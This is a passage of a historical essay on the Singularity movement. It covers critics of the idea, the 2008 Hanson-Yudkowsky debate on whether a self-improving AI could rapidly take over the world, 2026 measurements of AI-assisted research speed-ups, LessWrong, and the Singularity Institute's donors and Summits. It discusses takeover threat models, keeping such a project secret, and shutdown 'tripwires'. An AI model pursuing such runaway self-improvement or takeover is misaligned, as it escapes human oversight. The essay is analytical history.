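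Jimf raised a harder problem about acting on improbable risks. He quoted Bertrand Russell's rule that when a mistake would be utterly disastrous, people should act only on what is probably true. Russell's example was burning heretics. "Utilitarian" objected that the rule would forbid most political campaigning and most cancer research, since one person's chance of changing the outcome is closer to 0.00001 than to 0.51. But a wasted donation to cancer research is not a disaster as a wrongful burning is. The objection works only if failing to save people is as bad as killing them, which "Utilitarian" believed and most people do not.

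Anissimov contributed one sarcastic remark to this thread, after jimf linked to a birthday message for Yudkowsky as a sign of hero worship.

### Which forecasts the critics could test

The sceptics reached their largest audience in June 2008, through an IEEE Spectrum special report that included Jones's article. The report also had articles on consciousness, robotics and economics, and a closing piece by Vinge, who still thought a hard takeoff was possible. Gizmodo quoted two of his reasons, that some malicious software already spreads very fast and that early humans changed the world far faster than other animals could.

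In *Singular Simplicity*, Nordmann (2008) disputed the idea that progress was speeding up. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aircraft, antibiotics and the computer, and in those years child mortality in industrial countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, born in 1956, had seen mainly the growth of computing and the arrival of the birth-control pill. He thought charts of rising productivity since 1750 showed the spread of capitalism rather than faster invention.

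Nordmann also mocked a forecast about devices that read signals from the brain. The devices carried 2 bits per minute in 2002 and 40 in 2006, so enthusiasts expected them to be as fast as speech by 2020. They were still slower in 2023, when a team at Stanford reported an implant that decoded a paralysed woman's attempted speech at 62 words per minute, less than half the speed of ordinary conversation. The enthusiasts were too optimistic about the date, but Nordmann underestimated how far the method could go.

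The history of invention that Nordmann and earlier sceptics described was evidence against Kurzweil's version of the Singularity but had little bearing on Good's. Yudkowsky himself told Horgan that the world changed more between 1930 and 1970 than between 1970 and 2010.

Unlike Nordmann, the statistician Cosma Shalizi said that the great break was real but already over. "The Singularity has happened; we call it 'the industrial revolution'", he wrote in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), dating its end to 1918. He argued that the period had shown the usual signs: unpredictable technical growth, a disorienting change in human life, the conquest of distance, and the fusion of people with machines. He also identified markets and bureaucracies as vast inhuman systems that process information and constantly expand.

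This is a good argument against defining the Singularity only as very great or unforeseeable change. But Shalizi wrote that his systems are "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence", so his argument doesn't address the smarter minds that Good and Vinge were talking about. A past break can also make a future one easier to believe in. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* notes that if economic history is a series of growth modes, as Robin Hanson proposed in 2000, another, much faster mode may follow. Makrehchi's *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) is more reassuring, concluding that none of these transitions was strictly a singularity because new norms and institutions eventually brought each one under control.

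Nick Szabo, who had been one of the Extropians, used economics against the idea of a general AI. He accepted that computers help to design better computers, and that this might speed up growth for a while. His argument ran roughly like this:

1. People have been handing over intelligence to machines piece by piece for centuries, starting with arithmetic and going on to accounting and typesetting.
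2. Each piece improves at its own pace, so no single quantity called intelligence is growing.
3. A program built for one job beats a general program at that job, just as specialised workers outproduce people who do everything.
4. A general AI would therefore lose in the market, and specialised programs would replace human work gradually, with no single moment of change.

Szabo supported the third step with a result from the theory of computation. A learner that knows nothing about its surroundings may need time that grows exponentially with their complexity, while one with built-in knowledge can be far faster. Yet companies now compete over general AI systems, and the same language model can translate, write programs and solve mathematical problems. Specialised chess programs still beat it at chess, so Szabo's third step holds there. The fourth does not follow, because one general system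 removes the need to build a separate program for every task. Szabo also expected all growth to level off at physical limits, but a reader replied that the known limits leave room for many more doublings.

The novelist Charles Stross doubted for a different reason that AI would take off. Readers of his novel *Accelerando* kept taking him for an "extropian zealot", he complained in a passage quoted in Hanson's *Stross on Singularity*, so in 2011 he set out his real views in *Three arguments against the singularity*. He admitted he could not prove there would be no singularity, but he expected people to build AIs with no sense of self that would treat their owners' needs as their own. Such an AI, he wrote, was not likely to give itself new motives any more than "your right hand is likely to grow a motorcycle". Boing Boing's *Skeptical take on Singularity* (2011) quoted his conclusion that the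 future held "increasingly solicitous machines" and no take-off, fast or slow.

Stross's forecast depends on what people choose to build and whether they succeed. Companies sell very attentive assistants, but they also train AI systems to pursue long tasks on their own. Stross also assumed that engineers would succeed in training a machine to adopt its owner's goals, a problem Yudkowsky thought nobody had solved.

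Almost none of this criticism could settle whether human-level AI was coming. In *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, the physicist Michael Nielsen split the forecast into steps and gave each a probability. He thought a reasonable person could put the first step anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. He would not take an estimate of 0.01 seriously, because it would require an insight into human thought that he believed nobody had. If three steps each had a range of 0.1 to 0.9, the probability of all three would lie between 0.001 and 0.73.

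Critics also challenged more specific claims. Jimf, writing from memory, said that a member of the SL4 list had once claimed he "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI at home, and that nobody there seemed to find this odd. "Utilitarian" agreed that the chance of such an accident was close to zero. He also said it was ridiculous for Goertzel to claim he could create the Singularity for $5 million.

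### The rapture of the geeks

Glenn Zorpette, the executive editor of IEEE Spectrum, opened the magazine's special report with an essay, *Waiting for the Rapture*. He began with the human longing to escape death, and noted that people called the Singularity "the rapture of the geeks". He was suspicious of forecasts that put the Singularity within the forecaster's own lifetime. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested a similar idea in 2012 on a collection of AI forecasts. More than a third of the forecasts put AI fifteen to twenty-five years away, but forecasters did not generally place it just before their own expected deaths.

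Zorpette's other argument was weaker. He asked why a journalist should doubt that some people now alive will live indefinitely, and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He conceded that some versions of the Singularity leave out everlasting life. A futurist blogger complained in *IEEE Spectrum issue on the Singularity* (2008) that the contributors had directed their scorn at immortality and uploading, which the blogger called "emotional distractions" from the important issues.

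Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, studied the resemblance more carefully in a 2008 article and his book *Apocalyptic AI* (2010). He compared popular books by Moravec, Kurzweil and others with ancient Jewish and Christian writings about the end of the world. In both he found people who feel out of place in the present world, expect a perfect new one and hope to enter it in better bodies. In the AI books, the better body is a computer that holds an uploaded mind. Geraci thought these promises also helped robotics and AI researchers win prestige and public money. He was explaining the books' appeal rather than judging their forecasts.

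Futurismic's *Singularity linkage* passed on Stross's account of a historical connection to Nikolai Fedorov, a devout nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox thinker who wanted science to raise the dead and whose ideas resembled those of the Extropians.

Reporters found mixed evidence that the movement resembled a religion. The New Atlantis started its blog Futurisms with live reports from the Singularity Summit in New York in October 2009. Its writer, Ari Schulman, thought the movement had technical means but ends "rather like those of a spiritual movement". Attendees asked one another whether they had seen Kurzweil, who ran twenty minutes over on the first day and on the second answered his critics mostly in the words of his own book. But The New Atlantis also reported that most of the conference consisted of dry technical talks, and that attendees kept wishing for more time to question the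 speakers.

Jimf believed the movement was a cult, meaning a group whose leader nobody may challenge. "Utilitarian" asked which leader he meant. Kurzweil, Bostrom, Goertzel and Yudkowsky constantly criticised one another, and each had some uncritical fans. The Institute's conference also included critics as speakers. The Kurzweil Library's *Intel CTO and Ray Kurzweil Among Visionaries Headlining Singularity Summit 2008* lists Horgan and Zorpette. So people at the time could see that the movement as a whole did not fit jimf's definition, although a smaller circle within it might have.

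Individual motives were much harder to establish. Anissimov himself listed "the desire to live forever (sometimes hidden in public)" among the traits that transhumanists shared. Yudkowsky told Goertzel on the SL4 list in January 2002 that his own motives were entirely altruistic. Goertzel doubted that anyone could know this about himself, and "Utilitarian", who supported the Institute, thought the claim of pure altruism was one of Yudkowsky's most suspect. Critics and supporters also disagreed about why Yudkowsky had named an AI Elisson. Jimf read the name as "Eli's son" and a sign of grandiosity, while "Utilitarian" said it was a joke.

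Even if the critics were right about all of these people, their escapism would tell us little about AI, because some people will be escapists whether or not an AI can improve itself. Tarleton granted that an idea that sounds religious is usually nonsense, but added that "reality is under no obligation to always conform" to that rule of thumb. Yudkowsky objected that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". In the LessWrong thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture*, a commenter gave a similar answer to the AI researcher Selmer Bringsjord, who with his co-authors had argued that Singularitarians believe on faith. The commenter wrote that if Bringsjord had reasons to think the Singularity improbable, he should simply give them.

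Bad motives do matter to anyone who relies on the believers' judgement. If someone took the Singularity more seriously because so many clever people expected it, and then learns that those people would have expected it whatever the evidence, they should return to their earlier opinion. They have no reason to think the Singularity less likely than they did before.

Yudkowsky also replied that "Apocalyptism", his name for the belief in some huge unspecified event, was nobody's thesis. This answers people who knew the movement only from newspapers. Horgan had been similarly careless before he interviewed Yudkowsky on video in 2008, and later wrote that the interview "didn't go well" because he had assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil. But Yudkowsky's reply doesn't answer Geraci or Carrico, who were describing specific promises that Kurzweil and Moravec had made in print.

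### A distraction from the present

None of these critics studied whether talk of the Singularity did harm, though they could have traced where money, press coverage and government attention went. Nordmann wrote that public debate was being "diverted from the real moral issues", and gave the example of the fear that doctors would soon diagnose many diseases they could not treat. He thought this unlikely, because a device could take more measurements from a drop of blood without helping doctors interpret them.

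Horgan's third objection, that the Singularity is a distraction, depends on his first, that the forecasts are improbable. Yudkowsky described two possible worlds to him. In the first, there is no intelligence explosion, or superintelligence turns out to be easy to control, and the money spent on the Institute could have bought mosquito nets that would have saved children from malaria. In the second, people buy the nets, nobody solves the problem of controlling AI, and the children grow up but are then killed by a superintelligence.

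One of Szabo's readers told him that an unfriendly superintelligence could be so bad that even people who thought it very unlikely should be concerned. The reader added that spending on the problem was small compared with other research and probably came mostly from private donors. Szabo answered that the probabilities were guesses, and that a risk someone puts at 1 percent might almost as easily be a millionth of that. For a danger that would kill eight billion people, the first figure means 80 million expected deaths and the second means 80. He thought the people asking for money should have to prove their case. The reader's point about private donors was a fair defence against the charge of wasting money, but it did not address worries about influence.

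Carrico's charge was about influence, and it doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible, because elitist habits of thought would be bad for democracy either way. He called the futurists marginal but also said that they had a profound effect on the present. To explain how both could be true, he pointed out that the free-market movement had also begun as an unpopular minority and had gone on to change the world. The comparison shows that a small group can gain such influence, but in 2007 he had little evidence that this one had. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made a related political charge many years later, when the ideas had far richer backers.

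Futurisms objected most to the word "inevitable". Its writers disagreed about whether the Singularity was possible, but The New Atlantis reported that they all thought it depended on human choice and would be a bad choice. They quoted the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, who called the myth of inevitability "a powerful tranquilizer of the conscience". When malicious software infected Anissimov's site, Schulman said that anyone who understood computer security would laugh at the idea of guaranteeing that a very complex program will be friendly. Yudkowsky also thought that nobody knew how to guarantee this. Schulman concluded that people should not build such a machine, while Yudkowsky concluded that someone had to solve the problem before a less careful group built one.

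## 2006 to 2009: the debate over how fast an AI could improve itself, and the start of LessWrong

Yudkowsky wanted a careful group to build a superintelligence before a careless one did, but the Institute had few people who could help him. Since 2003 he had hoped to attract exceptional programmers with a book about rationality, the skill of forming accurate beliefs and making good decisions. He eventually wrote it as hundreds of blog posts. In November and December 2008 he argued on the same blog with its founder, the economist Robin Hanson, about whether a single AI could improve itself so quickly that it would take over the world.

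### From AI design to human reasoning

Yudkowsky's "An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning" (2003) taught readers how to adjust a belief to new evidence. Its main example is a test for breast cancer. Suppose 1 percent of women at a routine screening have the disease, and the test detects 80 percent of cases but also gives a positive result to 9.6 percent of healthy women. Among 10,000 women, 80 of the 100 with cancer test positive, and so do about 950 of the 9,900 without it. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or about 7.8 percent. Yudkowsky wrote that most doctors guess between 70 and 80 percent.

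Hanson started Overcoming Bias, a blog about systematic errors of this kind, in November 2006. Yudkowsky soon wrote more for it than anyone else, about one post a day for long stretches. His posts, later known as the Sequences, covered probability, evolution, language and morality. He had reason to care about such errors, since he had believed for years that any sufficiently intelligent machine would turn out moral.

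The posts also prepared readers for Yudkowsky's views on AI. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (December 2008), he asked them to compare how "lawful" intelligence had seemed before they started reading the blog with how it seemed now. People who think intelligence follows rules will find it easier to believe that engineers could improve it.

Meanwhile he published no new AI designs. According to Timelines Wiki, Ben Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in 2007 and later led OpenCog, an open-source AI project. Under the December post, one commenter complained that nobody had seen any progress on Friendly AI since 2004. Another replied that Overcoming Bias was getting more than a quarter of a million page views a month. If the main shortage was of people, that readership was some progress, but it brought no one closer to a design.

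### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also expected intelligent machines to transform the world, and he based his forecast on earlier transformations. In "Economics of the Singularity", written for IEEE Spectrum's June 2008 special report, he divided human history into growth modes, long periods in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady rate.

| Growth mode | Time for the economy to double | Speed compared with the mode before |
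|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 280 times |
| Industry | about 15 years | 60 times |

If a fourth mode speeds growth up by 60 times again, the economy will double every three months and grow sixteenfold in a year. If it speeds growth up by 280 times, the economy will double about every three weeks. Hanson thought the most likely cause was the copying of human brains into computers, because factories can make computers far faster than people can raise and train workers. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) cited Hanson's 1998 forecast of a doubling time between a month and a year. He pointed out that Hanson's model of such an economy contained no mind smarter than a human.

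The forecast rests on only two changes of mode. The figures for hunters come from rough guesses of population, and the pattern doesn't explain why a third change should happen or resemble the first two. It also leaves open who would benefit, the question Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about most.

### UberTool and Douglas Engelbart

On 12 November 2008 Hanson asked his readers to imagine a company called UberTool, whose tools help improve one another. It keeps its best improvements to itself and uses them to make its own toolmakers more productive. It reveals itself only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of success. Yudkowsky answered that the tools would have to be an innovation on the scale of animal or human brains. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013)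 reprinted Hanson's post with the rest of the argument.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had already come close to trying it. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better computer tools, and he led a skilled team that did this for years. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing and linked documents. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and his team scattered. Hanson doubted that seeing a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. Most tools also need "thousands of small insights", he wrote, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

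Hanson then listed conditions that decide how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap is wider when:

- past wins make the next win easier;
- quality depends on a few crucial choices rather than many small ones;
- competitors can keep their methods secret;
- the winner does not need to buy anything from the others.

He conceded that a single winner was possible, because the earliest form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of its rivals. But the gains from farming and industry spread much more widely, mainly, he thought, because information had become harder to keep secret. He expected AI to develop in the same way, among many firms that copied and traded with one another.

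Yudkowsky accepted every item on the list and suggested more, including "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes something it can use to compete. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson added many of the suggestions, but wrote that he was not sure he understood recursivity and did not see why AIs would have more of an advantage than human teams with good tools.

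### Yudkowsky's chain reaction

Yudkowsky used "recursion" to mean that an AI could improve its own ability to make improvements. Farmers, scientists and computer engineers like Engelbart's all used their gains to make better tools, but they couldn't enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could buy more hardware, run faster and, like the seed AI Yudkowsky had once planned, rewrite its own methods of thinking. He therefore thought that a growth curve drawn from human history was a poor guide to what an AI would do.

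He went back to his comparison with a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron produces k more on average. Suppose each improvement to an AI leads to k further improvements. The first leads to k, those lead to k², and so on. If k is less than 1, the total is 1 + k + k² + ... = 1/(1 − k). If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| k | Total after 10 rounds | Total after 100 rounds | Total in the end |
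|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.9 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 10.5 | 64 | 100 |
| 1 | 11 | 101 | no limit |
| 1.01 | 11.6 | 173 | no limit |
| 1.1 | 18.5 | about 152,000 | no limit |

An AI with a k of 0.99 will stop improving, while one with a k of 1.01 won't. After ten rounds the two look almost the same, so they are easy to confuse from early results alone.

In his 2013 report he described how Fermi's team started its reactor. The team pulled out a control rod six inches at a time, and after each pull the number of neutrons rose and then levelled off. Before the last pull, Fermi announced that this time the number would keep climbing. He could predict this because he understood the atoms, whereas somebody who knew only a graph of the earlier pulls would have expected it to level off again. After that pull, the number doubled every two minutes.

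The reaction was that slow only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late. Without them, k was 0.9946. If the prompt neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second. For an AI, software improvements are like the prompt neutrons, and improvements that require a new chip factory are like the late ones. Yudkowsky thought an AI could pass the critical point with only software improvements and existing computers.

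The comparison also shows the weakness of his case, because Fermi had calculated when the reaction would sustain itself, and Yudkowsky admitted that nobody understood thinking well enough to do the same for AI. His best evidence that k might be high came from human evolution. Natural selection did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains did not become drastically harder to find. But evolution is a blind search over millions of years, and an engineer may run out of ideas sooner.

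Yudkowsky described the opposite case fairly. For many problems in computer science, each further gain takes many times more computing than the last. If an AI's gains grow only with the logarithm of its effort, 1,000 units of effort bring a gain of 6.908. If the AI adds this gain to its effort and tries again, it gets 6.915, and more rounds change almost nothing. He called this outcome an intelligence fizzle.

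### Two years, secrecy and war

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky expected the explosion to be fast by human standards, but thought his argument would hold even if it took two years. A processor that performs two billion steps a second gets through about 10¹⁵ steps in a week and 10¹⁷ in two years. Many people took him to be making the stronger prediction that the explosion would happen within days.

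Hanson replied that if people could see the AI after one year, they would have a year left to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". One of his readers cited Apple and the hedge funds as proof that companies can keep secrets, and another asked what the Institute would do if a programmer threatened to go public unless it changed the AI's goals. Allowing two years made Yudkowsky's forecast more believable, but it also meant that the project had to stay secret for the forecast to hold.

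Hanson also had a moral objection. Yudkowsky did not want programmers to write their own values into a Friendly AI, and proposed instead that it should act on what humanity as a whole would want if people knew more. But Hanson wrote that many people would still see an attempt to build an AI to take over the world "as an act of war against them". Yudkowsky thought this was like calling George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy. He was defending his intentions, but a government that learned of such a project would have only the builders' word about what they intended.

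They also disagreed about what intelligence consists of. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat, the author of Eurisko, had people type common-sense knowledge into a computer. If intelligence is mostly a large stock of knowledge, no small team can suddenly leap ahead. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly the ability to learn. In his view, building a mind with that ability depended on a few deep insights, so whoever found them first might leave everyone else behind.

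In June 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in person at Jane Street, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. In September 2013 the Institute, by then called MIRI, published the posts and a transcript as a book. It included a technical report from that year in which Yudkowsky asked researchers to measure the returns that an AI gets from improving itself.

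### What the measurements of 2026 show

Researchers now have some measurements. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out when AI progress would speed up by itself, without more chips or more human researchers. This is close to Yudkowsky's condition for prompt neutrons. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and their rough calculation goes like this:

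1. In recent years research effort and the efficiency of AI training have both tripled annually, so 1 percent more effort brings about 1 percent more efficiency.
2. Training that is 1 percent more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must add at least 1 percent to research effort. That works out at about 15 percent for each whole point.
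4. Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Claude's score had risen 16 points since early 2025, and a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent a point.

On these figures, k is a little under 0.6, and the feedback roughly doubles the effect of any outside improvement and then stops. Cunningham and colleagues thought the fourfold figure was very likely too high, but they thought the return per point was rising. Two of them wrote in a METR note that the calibration was "very loose" and that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

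Progress at Anthropic has already sped up. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks there from August to October 2026. It reported that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the speed-up. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Even a confirmed doubling would not show that k has passed 1, because a k of 0.5 is enough to double the total.

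Staff with access to Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about twelve times as productive. The company is not moving twelve times as fast, so if they are right, something else must be holding research back. Cunningham and colleagues discuss how this could happen. If two steps of training each use half of the computing and AI eliminates the computing needed for one of them, training still needs half as much computing as before. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that picks apples, and ask how much of its work is only the low-hanging fruit.

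OpenAI's figures are similarly uneven. In *Research acceleration*, the company reported that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25 percent at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that some systems can improve the way they improve in limited settings, but that nobody has shown this to accelerate reliably.

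Yudkowsky was right that AI would help build better AI, and that machines that learn would beat machines whose knowledge was entered by hand. So far, he has been wrong that a well-designed mind would need less data than a person and that a small group could build it. Today's models learn from far more text than anyone could read, and large companies train them on enormous numbers of chips.

Hanson's picture of several rival firms and many small insights fits the industry better. But nobody has copied a human brain into a computer, and the economy has not entered a new growth mode. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

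Hanson's view that information leaks between competitors is harder to judge. The Indian Express reported that the models behind Anthropic's acceleration are unreleased, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing it would reveal commercial secrets and help others go faster. A company that keeps its best tools for its own toolmakers is doing part of what Hanson imagined UberTool would do. But Anthropic also sells its models, and OpenAI reports progress of its own, so there is no sign yet that one firm is moving far ahead of the rest.

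The secrecy also makes the findings hard to check. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that METR has close ties to the industry and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public when the report appeared. A company in that position gains from seeming to speed up. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz did not share these doubts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he wrote that a naive extrapolation put fully automated self-improvement less than a year away, though he acknowledged that the estimates might be wrong.

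None of this settles the 2008 argument. The *Technical primer* from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that people still choose the research priorities and judge the results. AISI is uncertain how far and how fast automation will go. Yudkowsky thought the explosion would begin, at the latest, once an AI could write its own textbooks on AI theory, and probably well before that. A k below 1 today is weak evidence of what k will be when AI systems are more capable. Most of the measurements also come from tasks with clear right answers, and a system could become very good at those without getting much better at anything else.

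### LessWrong

Yudkowsky opened LessWrong in February 2009, two months after the main debate ended, with his posts from Overcoming Bias as its first material. Members could publish their own posts and vote on one another's, so the site did not depend on one or two writers as Overcoming Bias had.

In its list of accomplishments for 2009, which Timelines Wiki quotes, the Institute said LessWrong introduced readers to the errors of reasoning that get in the way of "careful thinking about optimal philanthropy" and about the problems people must solve before anyone builds a provably friendly AI. It also called the site "a key venue for SIAI recruitment". That year the Institute set up a Visiting Fellows Program, and many of the fellows had first heard of the Institute through LessWrong. Yudkowsky finished the Sequences in April 2009, six years after he told the SL4 list about the book.

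## 2005 to 2013: donors, Singularity Summits and the change of name

LessWrong brought the Institute readers and recruits, but the Institute could pay for its fellows only because a few rich donors had begun giving it money three years before the site opened. In its early years volunteers did much of the work, and the Institute paid Yudkowsky through research grants instead of a salary. *SIAI* (2011), a review of the Institute's tax forms by a LessWrong member with no connection to it, reports that the Institute ended 2004 with about $32,450.

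Tyler Emerson became the Singularity Institute's first executive director in March 2004. In February 2005 the Institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area, near the Silicon Valley investors who Yudkowsky had hoped in 2000 would pay for the project.

### Thiel, Tallinn and other donors

The most important of these investors was Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal who ran an investment fund. Between 20 December 2005 and 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the Institute up to $100,000. Other donors gave the full amount, so the Institute received $200,000, about six times what it held at the end of 2004. Thiel joined its board of advisers a few days before the deadline. According to Timelines Wiki, he and later his foundation remained important donors until 2015. Emerson told Fight Aging! that he didn't deserve all the credit, because Thiel had been impressed by Yudkowsky's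 work.

The Institute soon depended on a few donors. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, which together made up most of that year's donations. *SIAI* admits having expected to find many small donors, adding, "I must have been out to lunch".

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who had helped create Skype, joined the main donors in the winter of 2010 to 2011. He and Edwin Evans offered to match gifts up to $125,000. In an exchange that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn said he valued the Institute's conference as a place to spread its ideas. He also wanted research on "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut down an AI if it behaved unexpectedly. He admitted that it was hard to judge the value of such tools so long before anyone needed them.

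### The Singularity Summits

The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. MIRI's *Singularity Summit* credits the Institute, Kurzweil and Thiel with founding the conference, but at the time Emerson asked Fight Aging! to make clear that the 2006 event was Stanford's. The university's Symbolic Systems Program organised it, and the Institute was one of three co-sponsors. Admission was free, and Upcoming's *Singularity Summit at Stanford* (2006) listed about 1,800 seats.

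*Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* preserves the programme, whose speakers held very different opinions. Kurzweil discussed whether the Singularity would begin with a hard or a soft takeoff, Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk, Yudkowsky on the intelligence explosion, and Drexler on nanotechnology. Max More asked whether superintelligence would bring "superwisdom". Sebastian Thrun spoke about the self-driving car his Stanford team had built. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter promised to try to "muse rationally" about the scenario, and the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow presented a choice between a Singularity and a dark age.

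The environmental writer Bill McKibben, who wanted people to renounce the most radical new technologies, called his talk "Being good enough". Bill Hibbard read the speakers' statements three days beforehand and complained that none of the speakers seemed likely to propose government regulation of intelligent machines. As he read the statements, some speakers wanted to build such machines and one wanted to forbid them.

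Publicity for the event used the word "singularity" in two senses. Upcoming's listing used Vinge's, the point past which present models of the future stop giving reliable answers, while other publicity used Kurzweil's. Boing Boing's *Singularity conference at Stanford on May 13* (2006) gave neither definition and printed Emerson's list of famous speakers, including Doctorow, who wrote for the site.

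Press coverage of the second Summit, held in San Francisco in September 2007, varied just as much. The *San Francisco Chronicle* ran the headline "Public meeting will re-examine future of artificial intelligence", while the magazine *Reason* asked in its own whether superintelligent machines would keep humans as pets. Each headline suited part of the programme, which ranged from Norvig's doubts about acceleration to Yudkowsky's three schools of thought about the Singularity.

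The 2007 Summit cost the Institute $101,577. From 2008 the Institute charged for tickets and accepted sponsors, and by 2010 the Summit was making a surplus. It moved to San Jose in 2008, then alternated between New York and the Bay Area until the last one in October 2012, and usually drew more than 800 people. Its subjects became broader still. The programme in *Singularity Summit 2009* (Orban, 2009) lists Thiel on macroeconomics and other speakers on ageing and the use of self-driving electric cars to save oil.

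ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* lists the Institute's income from its tax filings for 2010 onwards. The programme income is largely from Summit tickets and sponsorship.

| Year | Gifts | Programmes | Sales of assets | Total income | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,002 | $158,891 | none | $914,898 | $644,669 |
| 2011 | $664,211 | $282,134 | none | $946,356 | $955,744 |
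| 2012 | $1,006,055 | $295,086 | $332,324 | $1,633,946 | $1,314,099 |
| 2013 | $1,329,419 | $1,203 | $365,806 | $1,722,383 | $702,093 |

### Goertzel and OpenCog

In 2007 the Institute made Ben Goertzel its director of research. He had his own design for a general AI, and his company Novamente had been writing code for it since 2001. In 2008 Novamente donated its code and the Institute gave a grant to create OpenCog, which anyone could download and change. That summer Google paid for 11 interns to work on it. All of Goertzel's work for the Institute was on OpenCog and related projects.

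OpenCog, with its public code and outside helpers, resembled the plan that Yudkowsky had published in January 2000 and dropped by September. Since then he had decided that a powerful AI would probably kill everyone unless its builders first solved the problem of its goals. If he was right, the Institute was paying for a project that would be dangerous if it succeeded, and anyone could copy the code. On its tax forms in those years, the Institute described its purpose as developing "safe, stable and self-modifying" AI and fostering a research community. This covered both men's work but did not specify which should come first.

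Goertzel preferred to build systems and learn from them. At the 2009 Summit he proposed virtual pets and robot children as steps towards a beneficial AI. Yudkowsky later wrote that he associated Goertzel with the complaint that life is uncertain and mathematical proof can't change that, though he wasn't sure Goertzel had been the first to make it. The complaint has some merit, because engineers usually make machines safe by testing them. Yudkowsky answered that nobody can learn from a test that kills the testers. Both men thought a beneficial AI was possible, but Goertzel thought the experiments had to come first.

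Emerson left early in 2009, and Michael Vassar became president. The Institute gave OpenCog less attention after that, and Goertzel stepped down in 2010.

### The theft

In November 2009 an intern at the Institute discovered that someone had been stealing from it. The Institute reported a loss of $118,803 on its tax form for that year, about 22 percent of a budget of $541,080. Timelines Wiki has conflicting accounts of whether a contractor or two former employees took the money. The Institute hired the intern as its chief compliance officer the following month. It also went to court, and by 2012 it had won judgments for much of the money.

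Many charities keep quiet about embezzlement. According to a comment under Muehlhauser (2012), *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, the board expected donors to punish it for being open about the theft. It reported the theft anyway because it thought it owed donors honesty and knew that an embezzler often robs several charities before one of them prosecutes. But no outside accountant had audited the institute's books at that time. One reader's friend, who was studying accounting, said he would never give to a charity without an audit.

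### Karnofsky's objections to Friendly AI

Donors to GiveWell, the charity evaluator, kept asking it about the Institute. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run GiveWell, wrote on its blog (2010) that he did not consider the Institute a strong opportunity for donors, but that he would attend the Summit to learn more. In February 2011 he interviewed the Institute's staff. The notes, which Open Philanthropy (2011) published, describe two books about rationality that Yudkowsky was writing and a plan for a panel of experts to make sense of research on subjects such as diet.

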